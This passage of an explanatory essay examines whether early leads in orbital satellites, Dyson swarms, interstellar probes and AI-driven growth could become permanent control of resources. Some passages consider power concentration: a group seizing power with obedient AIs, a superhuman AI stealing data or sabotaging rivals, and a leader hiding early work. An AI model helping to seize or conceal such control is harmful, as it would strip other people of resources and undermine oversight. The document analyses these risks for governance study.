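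There are serious doubts about whether orbital data centres will be profitable. Launches are still too expensive, and a broken chip is almost impossible to repair. Cooling is difficult because a vacuum carries no heat away, so the satellites would have to radiate it from large panels. Leicht thinks companies are likely enough to solve these problems that governments should start planning for orbital data centres in the 2030s.

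SpaceX applied in January 2026 for up to a million satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 km. According to the FCC's notice, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), SpaceX asked to be exempt from deployment deadlines and from the bond it would forfeit for missing them. It also asked the FCC to consider its application outside a processing round, in which the commission gathers competing applicants so that they can share frequencies on equal terms.

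The FCC approved the constellation on 25 November 2026, with conditions. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* gives the top altitude as 1,002 km, half what SpaceX requested. Starmind may use radio only for backup and emergency control, must coordinate with existing and future users of those frequencies, and has no protection from their interference. The first satellite must be working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and all of them by 2040. The deadlines are 7, 9, 12 and 14 years after approval, the same pattern as the ITU's milestones.

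Starmind's timetable is generous by the FCC's earlier standards. The FCC approved Amazon's Leo internet constellation in July 2020 on the condition that Amazon launch half the satellites within six years and the rest within nine. Under Starmind's timetable, Amazon would have had until 2027 to launch one satellite.

Amazon, the American Astronomical Society and the satellite operator Viasat objected to Starmind. According to Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, the FCC answered that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. Smith adds that nine companies, five of them American, are planning orbital data centres, and that only SpaceX's application has succeeded so far.

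### How many satellites low orbit can hold

Researchers often suggest a safe limit of around 100,000 working satellites, but no single number is reliable. The limit depends on how large the satellites are, how well operators steer them and how many break down.

A simple calculation shows why. If satellites move at random through a layer of space, the expected number of collisions per second is

N² × σ × v / (2V)

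Here N is the number of satellites, σ is the target area each presents to the others, v is their relative speed and V is the volume of the layer. Suppose 10,000 satellites share the layer between 500 and 600 km, collide if their centres come within 10 metres, and meet at 10 km a second. Without steering, two would collide about every four days. Similarly, Sarah Thiele and colleagues calculated in 2025 that if all satellites lost the ability to manoeuvre, a collision would probably follow within a week, compared with several months in 2018.

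Now suppose that steering prevents 99.99% of these collisions.

| Satellites in the layer | Collisions without steering | Collisions with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 83 a year | 1 every 120 years |
| 100,000 | 8,300 a year | 1 every 14 months |
| 1,000,000 | 830,000 a year | 83 a year |

Ten times as many satellites means 100 times as many collisions, because each new satellite endangers all the others. Larger satellites increase the risk further. But if steering were 100 times more reliable, 100,000 satellites would be as safe as 10,000.

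Satellites follow predictable paths, so a single operator can arrange its own so that they never meet. Their dangerous encounters are more often with dead satellites, debris and other companies' satellites. A region of orbit can therefore hold far more satellites if one owner controls them all than if ten owners do, which gives regulators an uncomfortable reason to favour the largest operator. Sharing data reduces this advantage, and in July 2026 the FCC (2026) adopted rules that require operators to share tracking data with one another.

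Dawn-dusk orbits fill up sooner than others because at a given altitude they all follow nearly the same path. A ring at 750 km is about 45,000 km long. If satellites stayed 50 km apart in rings 1 km apart in height, the space between 500 and 1,000 km would hold about 450,000 satellites. These spacings are invented, and operators could fit in more satellites by packing them closer together or tilting the rings slightly. Still, a million-satellite constellation could take most of the best positions. SpaceX also applied for orbits at another angle, where sunlight is less constant.

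### Filing early or launching fast

For a geostationary satellite, early filing can matter more than rockets, since anyone with enough money can buy a launch. In low orbit, launch capacity has mattered much more. OneWeb, a London-based competitor of Starlink, filed with the ITU before SpaceX for some of the main frequencies both use. It went bankrupt in 2020, recovered under new owners and built a constellation of about 650 satellites. SpaceX now has more than ten times as many. The two companies agreed in 2022 on how to avoid interfering with each other.

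SpaceX made 165 launches in 2025, about half the world's total, and put more than 3,000 Starlink satellites into orbit. Amazon has plenty of money but fell behind its FCC deadline, and in January 2026 it asked for two more years, partly because it couldn't get enough rockets. It has even bought launches from SpaceX.

Suppose that low orbit can hold 100,000 satellites, and a leader with 10,000 already there launches 3,000 more each year. A late owner that launches at the same rate ends up with 45,000, or 45%. If it launches a third as many each year, it ends up with 22.5%. The leader's existing satellites reduce the late owner's share by 5 percentage points from an even split, and its own slower launches reduce it by another 22.5.

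Competitors have been slow to copy SpaceX's rockets, even though the rockets are reproducible and everyone can see how SpaceX lands and reuses them. SpaceX first landed the booster of an orbital rocket in December 2015, and the next company to do so was Blue Origin, in November 2025. Launch sites are also scarce. Leicht notes that they take a long time to build and even longer to get permits for, and that few democratic countries are well placed to launch into dawn-dusk orbits.

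Having an early claim to frequencies still matters for services such as satellite phones. Globalstar and Iridium were among the first companies licensed to offer these in the 1990s. The FCC (2026) dismissed requests from SpaceX and three other companies for access to some of the bands used for these services. A rich latecomer can sometimes buy access. In September 2025, SpaceX agreed to pay EchoStar, an established satellite company, about $17 billion for frequency licences.

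The rules on sharing help late owners more than expiry does. In 2023 the FCC decided that constellations from an earlier processing round would lose their protection against later ones after ten years, and would then have to share on equal terms. A late owner can also use a frequency in places or at times that don't affect the holder. But these rules concern radio, and no international body allocates physical room in low orbit or obliges an operator to leave any for others. A satellite lasts only about five years, but an owner with enough rockets will normally replace it and keep the room.

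Data centres that communicate by laser depend even less on filing, because the ITU's rules don't cover light. Their operators compete mostly on how fast they can launch. At 30 satellites a launch, Starmind would need about 33,000 launches, or 200 years' worth at SpaceX's 2025 rate. If the satellites last five years, replacing them would take 18 launches a day. SpaceX is relying on Starship, a much larger rocket that it hopes to fly many times a day, but the full constellation may never exist.

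Competitors therefore have some years before the best orbits could fill up. Governments could use that time to cap how many positions one owner may hold. But the FCC can't set such a cap for Chinese constellations, and the Chinese government has little reason to accept one while SpaceX is so far ahead.

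## Solar energy and materials in space

Satellites near the Earth can collect only a tiny part of the Sun's energy. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts in all directions, and less than half a billionth of that reaches the Earth. People use about 17 terawatts, according to *Which occurs first*, a post about a bet on whether humanity will harness the Sun before world output grows fivefold. The Sun therefore produces about 22 trillion times as much power as people use.

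Solar farms on Earth would have to cover 23% of the land to supply a hundred times today's electricity. Collectors in space that turned a third of the light they caught into electricity could supply the same amount by capturing about three trillionths of the Sun's output. An owner who built industry in space could eventually outgrow everyone who stayed on Earth.

Sunlight is in fixed supply, and it is a rival asset because light that one collector absorbs can't reach another behind it. The materials for building collectors are also rival, but far more plentiful.

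### What a Dyson swarm would need

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with solar collectors. A solid shell would be mechanically impossible, so people now usually imagine a Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate collectors orbiting the Sun. A swarm at Mercury's distance that caught all the Sun's light would have about 80 million times the Earth's surface area.

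Rockets from Earth could never carry that much material. Robots would have to mine it in space and use some of it to build more robots, power stations and factories. If a factory can build a copy of itself in a year, and every copy does the same, there are about a thousand factories after 10 years and a million after 20. In 1980, NASA had a design for a self-replicating factory on the Moon, but nobody has built anything close to one.

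Some published figures for Dyson swarms are hard to believe. *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm* describes 5.5 billion satellites, built on Mars, that would collect between 0.74% and 2.77% of the Sun's output. Each satellite would have to be larger than France to collect even 0.74% at Mars's distance from the Sun.

### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known construction model comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*. They imagine robots dismantling Mercury, which is rich in metal and close to the Sun. Their main assumptions are:

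- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight that falls on a collector becomes useful power for the mining operation.
- A tenth of that power lifts material off the planet, at about 9 megajoules a kilogram. The rest goes into processing or is lost.
- Half of the material is suitable for collectors, which weigh about 4 kilograms per square metre.
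- Turning material into collectors and moving them into orbit takes five years.

Each square metre of collector at Mercury's distance from the Sun receives about 9,000 watts, of which about 300 go into lifting material. That lifts roughly a tonne a year, enough to make about 134 square metres of new collector. Over a five-year cycle, one square metre provides the material for about 670 more.

The power supply doesn't grow for the first five years, because the first new collectors aren't yet in place. It then jumps every five years until the jumps merge into steady growth, with the supply doubling about every eight months. The robots finish dismantling Mercury after 31 years and 85 days. About 98% of the planet would still be there four years before the end, because the supply doubles six times in those years.

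Armstrong and Sandberg meant to show that such a project is physically possible, not to predict how anyone would do it. In a talk on the same model, Armstrong called the scenario unrealistic because a real project would take 15 years or less. Armstrong also guessed that the whole world, if it wanted to, could put the first square kilometre of panels on Mercury in about 15 years.

Heat could make the project much slower. In the model, lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes 9 megajoules, and processing and losses use another 81. Much of that 81 would end up as heat, and far less would be enough to vaporise a kilogram of rock. The robots would have to waste much less energy or do most of the processing away from the planet. A shortage of some rare material needed for electronics could also slow the project.

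Ordinary materials are unlikely to run out. The model's collectors are half a millimetre thick if made of iron, but Armstrong and Sandberg think a film one thousandth of a millimetre thick on a light frame is more likely. At that thickness, the film for a whole swarm would weigh about a seventh as much as the asteroid belt. A late owner who couldn't get any of Mercury could therefore still build a swarm, as long as some sunlight remained unclaimed.

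### What a head start would be worth

Suppose two owners with identical machines mine the same stock of material without interfering with each other. Their projects start at the same size, but one starts later. The later owner's final share depends on how long its delay is compared with the projects' doubling time.

| Late owner's delay | Industry doubles every 2 years | Every 8 months | Every month |
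|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 49% | 48% | 33% |
| 6 months | 46% | 37% | 2% |
| 1 year | 41% | 26% | 0.02% |
| 2 years | 33% | 11% | Almost nothing |

If heat or a rare material limited growth to a steady pace instead, a late starter would lose much less, as in the version of the race for 100 sites where capacity never grew.

A late owner can also catch up by starting with a larger project. By one estimate based on the Mercury model, the leader's collectors would grow 80-fold in four years. If the leader started by spending $500 million, an owner starting four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. That is less than the cost of a one-gigawatt AI campus, though launching so much equipment at once might be impossible.

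That estimate's author believes that a single company or state could win control of the long-run future in this way. The author divides the competition into three stages, for the Earth, for the Sun's energy and for the rest of the galaxy, and thinks the winner of one stage can keep everyone else out of the next. The author guesses that the first stage will settle about 70% of the long-run future and the second about 30%, leaving almost nothing for the third. Even a thousandth of a full swarm would produce more than seven billion times the power people use now, and it would need only ten more doublings to be complete.

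The author also thinks a leader might hide the early work, since thin collectors are almost invisible from the side and a mining company has an innocent reason to build some. But the author gives this only about a 20% chance of working, and even then it wouldn't work for long.

Several readers objected. One argued that anybody who could build self-replicating industry in space could also build it on Earth, where every capable owner would already be expanding as fast as possible. This reader concluded that long delays would be rare, since no such owner would sit idle for a year. The author replied that a weaker state might invest everything in space while its competitors concentrated on Earth, and later overtake them.

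Another reader compared today's space-mining companies with a medieval blacksmith who hopes to run a modern battery factory. Closing that gap quickly would take a larger effort than the Apollo programme, and nobody could keep such an effort secret. This seems right for the next few years, but the argument is weaker if AI has already sped up engineering enormously.

A late owner may also be able to fight back by putting collectors closer to the Sun, where they would shade the leader's. At half the distance, a complete swarm needs only a quarter of the area. In the three-stage argument, shading is a reason to expect a single winner, but a latecomer could use it as easily as a leader. Heat limits this approach too, since a dark sheet at a tenth of Mercury's distance from the Sun would reach about 1,400°C, close to the melting point of iron.

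### What the law allows

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which all the major space powers have joined, rules out national claims even "by means of use or occupation", so a state can't legally annex Mercury by covering it with robots. The treaty is less clear about whether a company may own metal it has mined from an asteroid.

*Star Wars*, from the British think tank Common Wealth, argues for a broad reading of the treaty, under which it bans private as well as national appropriation because private property depends on a state to guarantee it. It says this was the usual interpretation until recently. But the United States and the Soviet Union both treated the Moon rocks they brought home as their own, and three fragments of the Soviet samples, about 0.2 grams in all, sold at auction in 1993.

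National laws increasingly favour space miners. In a 2015 law, the United States let its citizens own, transport and sell the resources they extract in space, while stating that it was not claiming any asteroid or planet. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. The 1979 Moon Agreement would have made the Moon's resources the common heritage of humanity, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

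In 2020 the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring space. About 60 countries had signed by the end of 2025, though not China or Russia. The accords state that extracting resources isn't inherently national appropriation. They also provide for safety zones, areas around a base or mine where others should give notice and coordinate before doing anything that might interfere.

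A safety zone is supposed to be temporary and no larger than the activity requires. It doesn't confer ownership, and others keep their right of access. But a mine that runs for 50 years could keep competitors away from the best deposit for that long. This matters most where good sites are few, as with the ridges near the Moon's south pole that get sunlight for most of the year.

Enforcement depends on individual governments. TalksOnLaw's *Outer Space*, based on an interview with the space lawyer Frans von der Dunk, explains that treaties and customary law set the main rules, which states implement through national regulation. The treaty requires each government to authorise and supervise its own companies. A company that dislikes one country's rules may be able to set up in another, much as SpaceX filed for satellites through Tonga.

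Nobody allocates sunlight or positions around the Sun, and a swarm of collectors that communicated by laser could largely avoid the filing system for satellites. An owner could fill the best region with collectors without claiming to own any of it. The treaty guarantees free access, but that would do little for a latecomer with nowhere to put its own collectors.

The law could still change before anyone builds a swarm. *Space governance*, by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, suggests that now could be an unusually good time to influence the rules, partly because launch costs are falling. States may find it easier to agree on shares while none of them knows who will be ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that they may not have long. It forecasts that AI will be able to drive a century's worth of technological progress in a few years, and lists races for resources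 in space among the problems that could arise in quick succession and be hard to reverse.

### Claims made before property rights exist

Beraja and Yuchtman, who also studied the early radio stations, describe a pattern in which an innovation makes a neglected resource valuable before anyone has settled who owns it. The innovator takes the resource in the hope of large profits, other people object, and courts or regulators then define the property rights, often approving what the innovator has already done.

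AI itself provides an example. Companies trained language models on huge amounts of online text without asking permission, and copyright holders sued. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle one case. Beraja and Yuchtman, writing while the cases against OpenAI were still unresolved, describe the companies as having gambled that courts and regulators would accept the practice. Google and Facebook had earlier done much the same with records of people's online activity. The US government fined Facebook $5 billion over privacy, but the advertising business built on those records survived.

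Beraja and Yuchtman turn the pattern into a model of economic growth. In standard models, companies innovate because they expect a temporary monopoly on the product. In theirs, the chance to take an unowned resource can be enough reason to innovate, so growth and conflict over property tend to occur together. They also discuss innovations that caused no conflict because the resource was abundant, nobody could exclude others from it, or ownership was already clear.

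Text is non-rival, so a latecomer could train on the same books and websites as the first company, if it could still get access to them. Oil is rival, and after Edwin Drake drilled the first American oil well in 1859, landowners above a shared reservoir found that they lost whatever oil a neighbour pumped out. American courts generally gave the oil to whoever brought it to the surface, which encouraged landowners to drill quickly and wastefully.

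Sunlight and the best orbits are more like rival assets such as oil than copyable knowledge such as text. If governments again approve early claims, an owner that ignores unclear rules will do better than one that waits for permission. A cautious owner could copy this behaviour only by giving up its caution. However, the cases come from industries that succeeded, so they probably understate how often premature claims fail. By contrast, the eight countries that claimed the geostationary orbit in 1976 gained very little.

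Perhaps only a few companies can make early claims in space. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) argues that reusable rockets, learning from frequent launches and making parts in-house give large launch companies increasing returns. It warns that such companies can use unclear law to legitimise what they do and take over state functions, such as setting standards.

### Whether a race to the stars would waste resources

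Outside the solar system, the assets at stake are the hundreds of billions of stars in this galaxy and billions of other galaxies. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asked what would happen if nobody could enforce property rights there. In his model, colonists settle around a star, build up industry and launch "seeds" towards more distant stars. Some move on quickly and others linger. Hanson argues that after many generations, only the descendants of colonists who kept up the highest sustainable average speed are still near the frontier, whatever most colonists originally wanted.

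The title refers to the danger that such colonists would use up each place to reach the next. In March 1998, Wei Dai asked on a mailing list whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions and leave their interiors almost untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay that way for long, but accepted that someone would need to work out a model. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008), the outcome depends on how strongly people coordinate at the crucial time.

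Wei Dai now cites Hanson's paper as a reason to doubt strategy-stealing, because real colonists might burn much of what they own, as the two players competing for a second galaxy do. Ryan Greenblatt expected little waste because an owner could use a very small fraction of its resources to send an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum speed, so burning more wouldn't help. Greenblatt wasn't very confident and hadn't studied the question closely.

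The faster a probe travels, the more fuel it must carry to stop at the other end of a million-light-year journey, even with a perfectly efficient rocket.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Arrival, in years after a light signal | Launch energy compared with 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 111,000 | 1 |
| 99% | 10,100 | 15 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 170 times |
| 99.99% | 100 | 1,750 times |

Each extra nine in a spacecraft's speed, such as going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light, takes at least ten times as much energy as the one before and saves only a tenth as much time. But if the galaxy goes to whoever arrives first, an owner who could already reach 99.9% might use ten times as much energy to arrive 900 years earlier.

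Greenblatt could answer that 1,750 times a very small amount may still be small. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that each probe delivers a 30-gram machine able to copy itself, a weight they chose partly because a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak. Sending two probes to each of 762 million galaxies at 80% of light speed, using fusion rockets, would take six hours of a full Dyson swarm's output. On similar assumptions but with perfect rockets, sending 40 probes to each of four billion galaxies at 99.99% of light speed would take about 19 hours of that output.

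These times depend heavily on the machine's weight. Armstrong and Sandberg's upper estimate is 500 tonnes, from a cautious 1980 design. With that payload, the six hours become 11,400 years and the 19 hours about 37,000 years. Both are short compared with the journey, but an owner in a race would then have to choose between launching probes and using its energy for anything else. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) accepts that sending probes wouldn't take much energy, but stresses that a change in our understanding of physics or cosmology could dramatically change the conclusions.

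Dust may matter more than energy. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits a probe with the force of a grenade. For the most distant galaxies, Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that an owner would have to launch about 31 probes for one to arrive. That number rises exponentially with the amount of dust, so if dangerous grains were ten times as common, the owner would need more than 700 trillion probes per galaxy by the same formula.

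Wei Dai partly accepted that extra speed eventually stops being worthwhile, but argued that an owner could still gain by sending more ships, including warships and escorts. Dai also questioned whether probes could fly straight to the most distant galaxies. If they had to stop on the way and could quickly turn a star's matter into energy, colonies along the way would have the means and the motive to keep racing.

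Armstrong and Sandberg reply to Hanson that long direct flights would remove most of the evolutionary pressure. If one solar system can send probes to every reachable galaxy, only two or three generations separate the original owner from its last colony, leaving little time for the fastest and most wasteful colonists to take over. *Relativistic Colonization* argues for a more efficient way to spread, closer to Hanson's picture. Refuelling stops help slower probes a great deal. Sandberg (2018) calculates in *Space races* that, at half the speed of light, one stop every billion years increases the distance they can reach by 86%.

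### Who wins a cheap race

A race that wastes little can still have a very unequal outcome. Sandberg considers two groups that start from the same place at the same time, know each other's plans and can't take what the other has already claimed. The richer group sends probes of the same weight to the same places as the other, but uses its extra energy to make them slightly faster, so it arrives first everywhere. This corresponds to an extremely large exponent *m* in Tullock's contest formula, where an owner with 51% of the resources would get everything.

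This is a serious failure of the strategy-stealing argument, because the smaller owner loses despite copying the larger one perfectly. Greenblatt's reply doesn't solve the problem. Even if racing consumes only a small part of the universe's resources, as Sandberg also concludes, it could still decide who gets the rest.

The smaller group can try to surprise the larger one, concentrate on a few targets, or collect resources nearby before setting off. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources flies 200 light years at 83% of light speed and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group can reach only 55% of light speed and would take 361 years. If it first spends 7 to 40 years gathering resources from neighbouring stars, it can overtake the leader, arriving after 214 years at best. But the richer group could have done the same, so this works only against a competitor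 that makes a mistake.

A maximum practical speed would help the smaller owner much more. Once dust, radiation or heat stops anyone from going faster, extra energy no longer guarantees an earlier arrival. Sandberg compares additional probes to lottery tickets. If an owner's chance of winning each galaxy is proportional to the number of probes it sends, an owner with 49% of the resources can expect about 49% of the galaxies, as the strategy-stealing argument predicts. Whether copying a rival's strategy preserves an owner's share may therefore depend on how much damage engineers can build a probe to withstand.

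### Values that favour expansion

In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two problems that people often confuse. In the first, competition makes everyone worse off, as in an arms race, so all sides have a reason to make a deal to avoid the waste. In the second, some owners have a competitive advantage because of what they value, and a deal may be impossible.

Carlsmith illustrates the second problem with "locust-like" values. A locust wants only to expand and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose that burning a galaxy would let a colonist reach the next one 1% faster. A locust would burn it, while an owner who wanted galaxies for people to live in, or even for making paperclips, would not. Nobody could bargain with the locust to save the galaxy, because burning it is part of what the locust wants.

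The usual answer is that other owners can behave like locusts during the race and pursue their own aims afterwards. This works if expansion uses few resources, because most stars would remain after the race, but not if keeping pace means using up nearly everything. The threat from locusts therefore depends heavily on the same facts about probes and dust as the dispute between Wei Dai and Greenblatt.

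In a comment on the talk, Greenblatt pointed out that a race to launch probes would penalise even owners without such strange values if they want time to reflect on what the future should contain. The race would also make it harder to put safeguards everywhere, for instance against vacuum decay. An obedient AI can launch a probe as quickly for a thoughtful owner as for a reckless one, but it needs the owner's permission to do so.

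Over long distances, a delay may matter little. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light years, travelling faster by a billionth of the speed of light makes up for a year's delay. In the million-light-year journey above, an owner could think for 9,000 years, launch at 99.9% of the speed of light, and still arrive before a competitor that had left immediately at 99%. The owner can't catch up this way if the competitor is already travelling at the maximum speed. Extra speed also helps little in competing for nearby stars, where a delay of decades could be decisive, or for the Sun's energy.

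Owners could also try to send out probes that claim star systems, defend them and wait for instructions while the owners reflect on how to use them. That would preserve most of their share, as long as they trusted the probes to obey orders that might arrive millions of years after launch.

### Attack and defence between stars

Greenblatt expects defence to be easier than attack in most respects, with a probability of perhaps 80%. On that basis, leaving locusts entirely unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The comment doesn't argue for the figure, but there are several reasons to think that a settled star system would be hard to conquer:

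- A defender has its star's energy close at hand, while an attacker has to send everything across light years.
- An attacker 100 light years away sees the target as it was 100 years ago, and its weapons take at least another 100 years to arrive. It can't know what defences will be waiting.
- A cloud of debris around the system could absorb the first strikes and give warning of the rest.
- Repairing damaged collectors is probably cheaper than sending more weapons.
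- A defender who is about to lose can destroy the resources, which leaves an attacker who wanted them with nothing. Sandberg relies on this threat to treat claims as secure.

The threat of destruction wouldn't deter a locust that was happy for the resources to be destroyed. A new colony would also be much weaker than an established one until it had its own swarm to power its defences, which might take 20 years.

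Easy defence should reassure anyone worried about locusts attacking settled worlds, but it also protects whoever settled first. If a latecomer would need five times the leader's resources to take a star system, it can't reverse the result of the original race, even with equally good AI. Strong defence therefore makes the years before settlement more important.

### Agreeing on rules before departure

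Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes settling the rules before anyone leaves the solar system. Every probe would have to carry a superintelligent AI that stopped its colony from seizing other people's resources, breaking limits on racing, causing enormous suffering or risking the destruction of the universe. The AI would also let new probes leave only if they carried a copy of it. A distant government couldn't enforce these rules, because news of a violation might take millions of years to reach the nearest galaxy.

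This would let late owners wait, reflect and still receive their share, as if an agreed division had replaced a priority rule. Forethought is unsure how much a free-for-all would waste, but thinks that in the worst case it could consume much of the available value and favour locusts.

The plan carries large risks. A badly chosen rule could last for billions of years, and a flaw shared by every copy of the AI would exist everywhere at once. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only a narrow set of rules. Every owner who could launch probes would also have to accept the plan, including any that expect to win the race. A leader with most of a Dyson swarm would have little to gain from agreeing, so late owners would have to get its agreement much earlier.

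## Whether a lead in knowledge can be turned into lasting ownership

An owner who starts late may eventually learn everything the leader knows, but by then the leader may have used its knowledge to acquire factories, sites or sunlight that the latecomer cannot gain by learning. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could change economic growth, examined this possibility for countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). RAND's report on early leads in AI, by the economist Tobias Sytsma, models a similar race between two economies.

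### Growth that speeds up

If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays larger by the same proportion. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all the work that people do. A country can't quickly turn extra income into more people, but it could use it to build more AIs and robots, which would produce income to build still more. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much.

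Davidson illustrates the idea with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose countries A and B don't trade with or copy each other. A starts with an output of 60, B starts with 40, and k is 0.0005, so A grows by 3% a year at first and B by 2%.

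| Year | A's output | B's output | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

B follows the same path as A, about 17 years behind. The equation eventually makes output infinite, which is impossible, so growth would have to level off. But if it levelled off when output was doubling every two years, A's 17-year lead would still equal eight doublings, and A would have more than 99% of the total. Davidson thinks machines could eventually double in number within weeks.

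### Trade and the lack of self-sufficiency

Countries that trade share in one another's growth, so Davidson treats a group of trading countries as a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it withdrew from trade and the other countries kept trading with each other, they would form an economy three times as large as the American one, and it would grow three times as fast. A country that wants to outgrow everyone else therefore must start with more than half of world output.

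The United States could hardly bargain for an increase in its share from a quarter to a half, because without a deal it would shrink towards irrelevance. Davidson thinks the natural bargain would leave every country's share unchanged, as the strategy-stealing argument implies.

The country that leads in AI might also pass half of world output by growing faster than other countries. Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If American output grew eightfold while everyone else's stayed the same, the United States would have 73%. China, starting from a fifth, would have 67% with the same growth. The comparison is loose, since Britain took four centuries and still produced less than a tenth of the world's output. An alliance could start from a stronger position, since by Davidson's figures the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce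 50.5%, though losing any one of them would take the alliance below half.

No country can make everything it needs, and without ASML's lithography machines the United States would have to rediscover decades of work before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. A leader with 60% of world output would still have 60% afterwards. If its output then doubled every year, it would return to its earlier level in about 19 months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

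This reply assumes that the break cuts both sides' output by the same proportion. If the leader's output fell to a third and everyone else's fell to half, a lead of 60 to 40 would become an even split. The side that owns the assets hardest to replace would lose less, and that may not be the side with the best AI.

### How fast knowledge would spread

The objection that Davidson takes most seriously is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Imitation is easier than invention, which helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States for long periods. Anyone who buys a new robot can also take it apart to learn how it works.

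Companies in the leading country would have good commercial reasons to share what they know. AI can supply ideas, but making things also takes factories, workers and raw materials, and most of these are outside any one country. In Davidson's example, American AIs tell German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots then build the next generation there. If a single American company sold the best AI, it might collect most of the profit, but if several competed, the German companies might keep most of it.

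A government that wanted its country to outgrow the rest of the world would have to ban many such sales. Both companies gain from a sale, but the buyer's country also learns something, and the seller has no reason to take that into account. A ban would make the leading country poorer at first but later increase its share of world output. Davidson doubts that Americans would want to impose one on friendly democracies. A ban seems more likely from a small group that had seized power with the help of obedient AIs, or from an American-led alliance that extended today's chip export controls against authoritarian states. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

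In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued by analogy with history that a lead in AI could be decisive even if AI improved gradually. Kokotajlo later added, in a discussion of Davidson's essay, that copying could fail even if nobody tried to prevent it. People take products apart, change jobs and steal secrets at human speed. If AI made the leader's research 100 times faster, unaided human imitators would be no faster than before. Leaks would also become rarer, because no human employee would know the important secrets.

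Davidson replied that the imitators would have AI too. Someone with a finished product to study has more clues than the inventor had, so AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing. Suppose people need a year to copy a product, and the leader's research runs at 100 times its normal speed.

| How much AI speeds up copying | Time to copy | Leader's progress in that time, in ordinary years |
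|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 year | 100 |
| 10 times | 5 weeks | 10 |
| 100 times | 4 days | 1 |

Kokotajlo agreed that other countries could keep up by copying if their AI were equally good, but expected it to be months behind when it mattered. If progress were about 100 times faster than usual, the four months by which open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones would equal 33 years of ordinary progress. Davidson conceded that Germany might well fail to keep up if it had to rely on AI six months behind the leader's. In a period of very fast progress, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast.

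Davidson and Kokotajlo both accept that competitors would eventually catch up if the leader left them alone. Davidson thinks they could catch up while the world still had years of factory-building ahead. Kokotajlo expects that by then the leader would own most of the world's useful machines or would have found a way to sabotage its competitors.

Companies that own scarce equipment could slow the leading AI developer. ASML might demand a large share of the profits before it cooperated, or wait six months and work with the second-best developer. Kokotajlo thinks a vastly superhuman AI would get around this, perhaps by buying ASML, stealing its data or outbidding it for its suppliers' parts. Davidson replied that ASML keeps much of what it knows offline and in its engineers' heads. He added that its factories contain many years of its suppliers' output, so replacing them would take many months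 even with far better AI. In this case, companies that lag in AI own the rival asset, and the leader has to bargain for it.

### Who would be next

Members of a winning alliance might worry that some of them would later be left behind. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control 1% of output. If 51 of them form a trading group and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresees this has a reason not to join the first group.

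Davidson doubts that the worry would stop a determined group. Some people would accept the risk, as people who stage coups do, and AI might help allies make promises they couldn't break. Davidson finds two other replies most convincing: a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and a national government could stop half of its economy from abandoning the other half. A small owner outside the alliance would have little reason to be reassured by either reply.

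### Taking unclaimed resources

Technology can't improve forever. Once it stops improving, latecomers can learn everything the leader knows, and a lead that consists only of knowledge disappears. Davidson's second argument is that the leader can make its advantage permanent by taking unclaimed resources, especially sunlight in space, before latecomers catch up.

A leader can turn its lead in knowledge into lasting ownership even if it takes only as much as its size would suggest. Suppose the leader owns 25% of the Earth's productive resources, and its technology produces 27 times as much from each unit as anyone else's. It would then produce 90% of the world's output.

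1. The countries divide the sunlight in space in proportion to their output, so the leader takes 90%.
2. Technology reaches its limits, and everyone else learns everything the leader knows.
3. On Earth, the leader's share of output falls back to 25%.
4. Space supplies vastly more energy than the Earth does, so the leader's share of all output stays close to 90%.

If the countries had waited until everyone had the same technology, the leader would have received only 25% of the sunlight. In this example, the other countries later copy the technology completely but still lose most of the sunlight they could have had.

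Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the solar system. It probably could if collectors in space doubled quickly and other countries started late. Davidson also counts patents among the resources a country could claim, but they are a poor basis for lasting ownership because they usually expire after 20 years and anyone may then use the invention.

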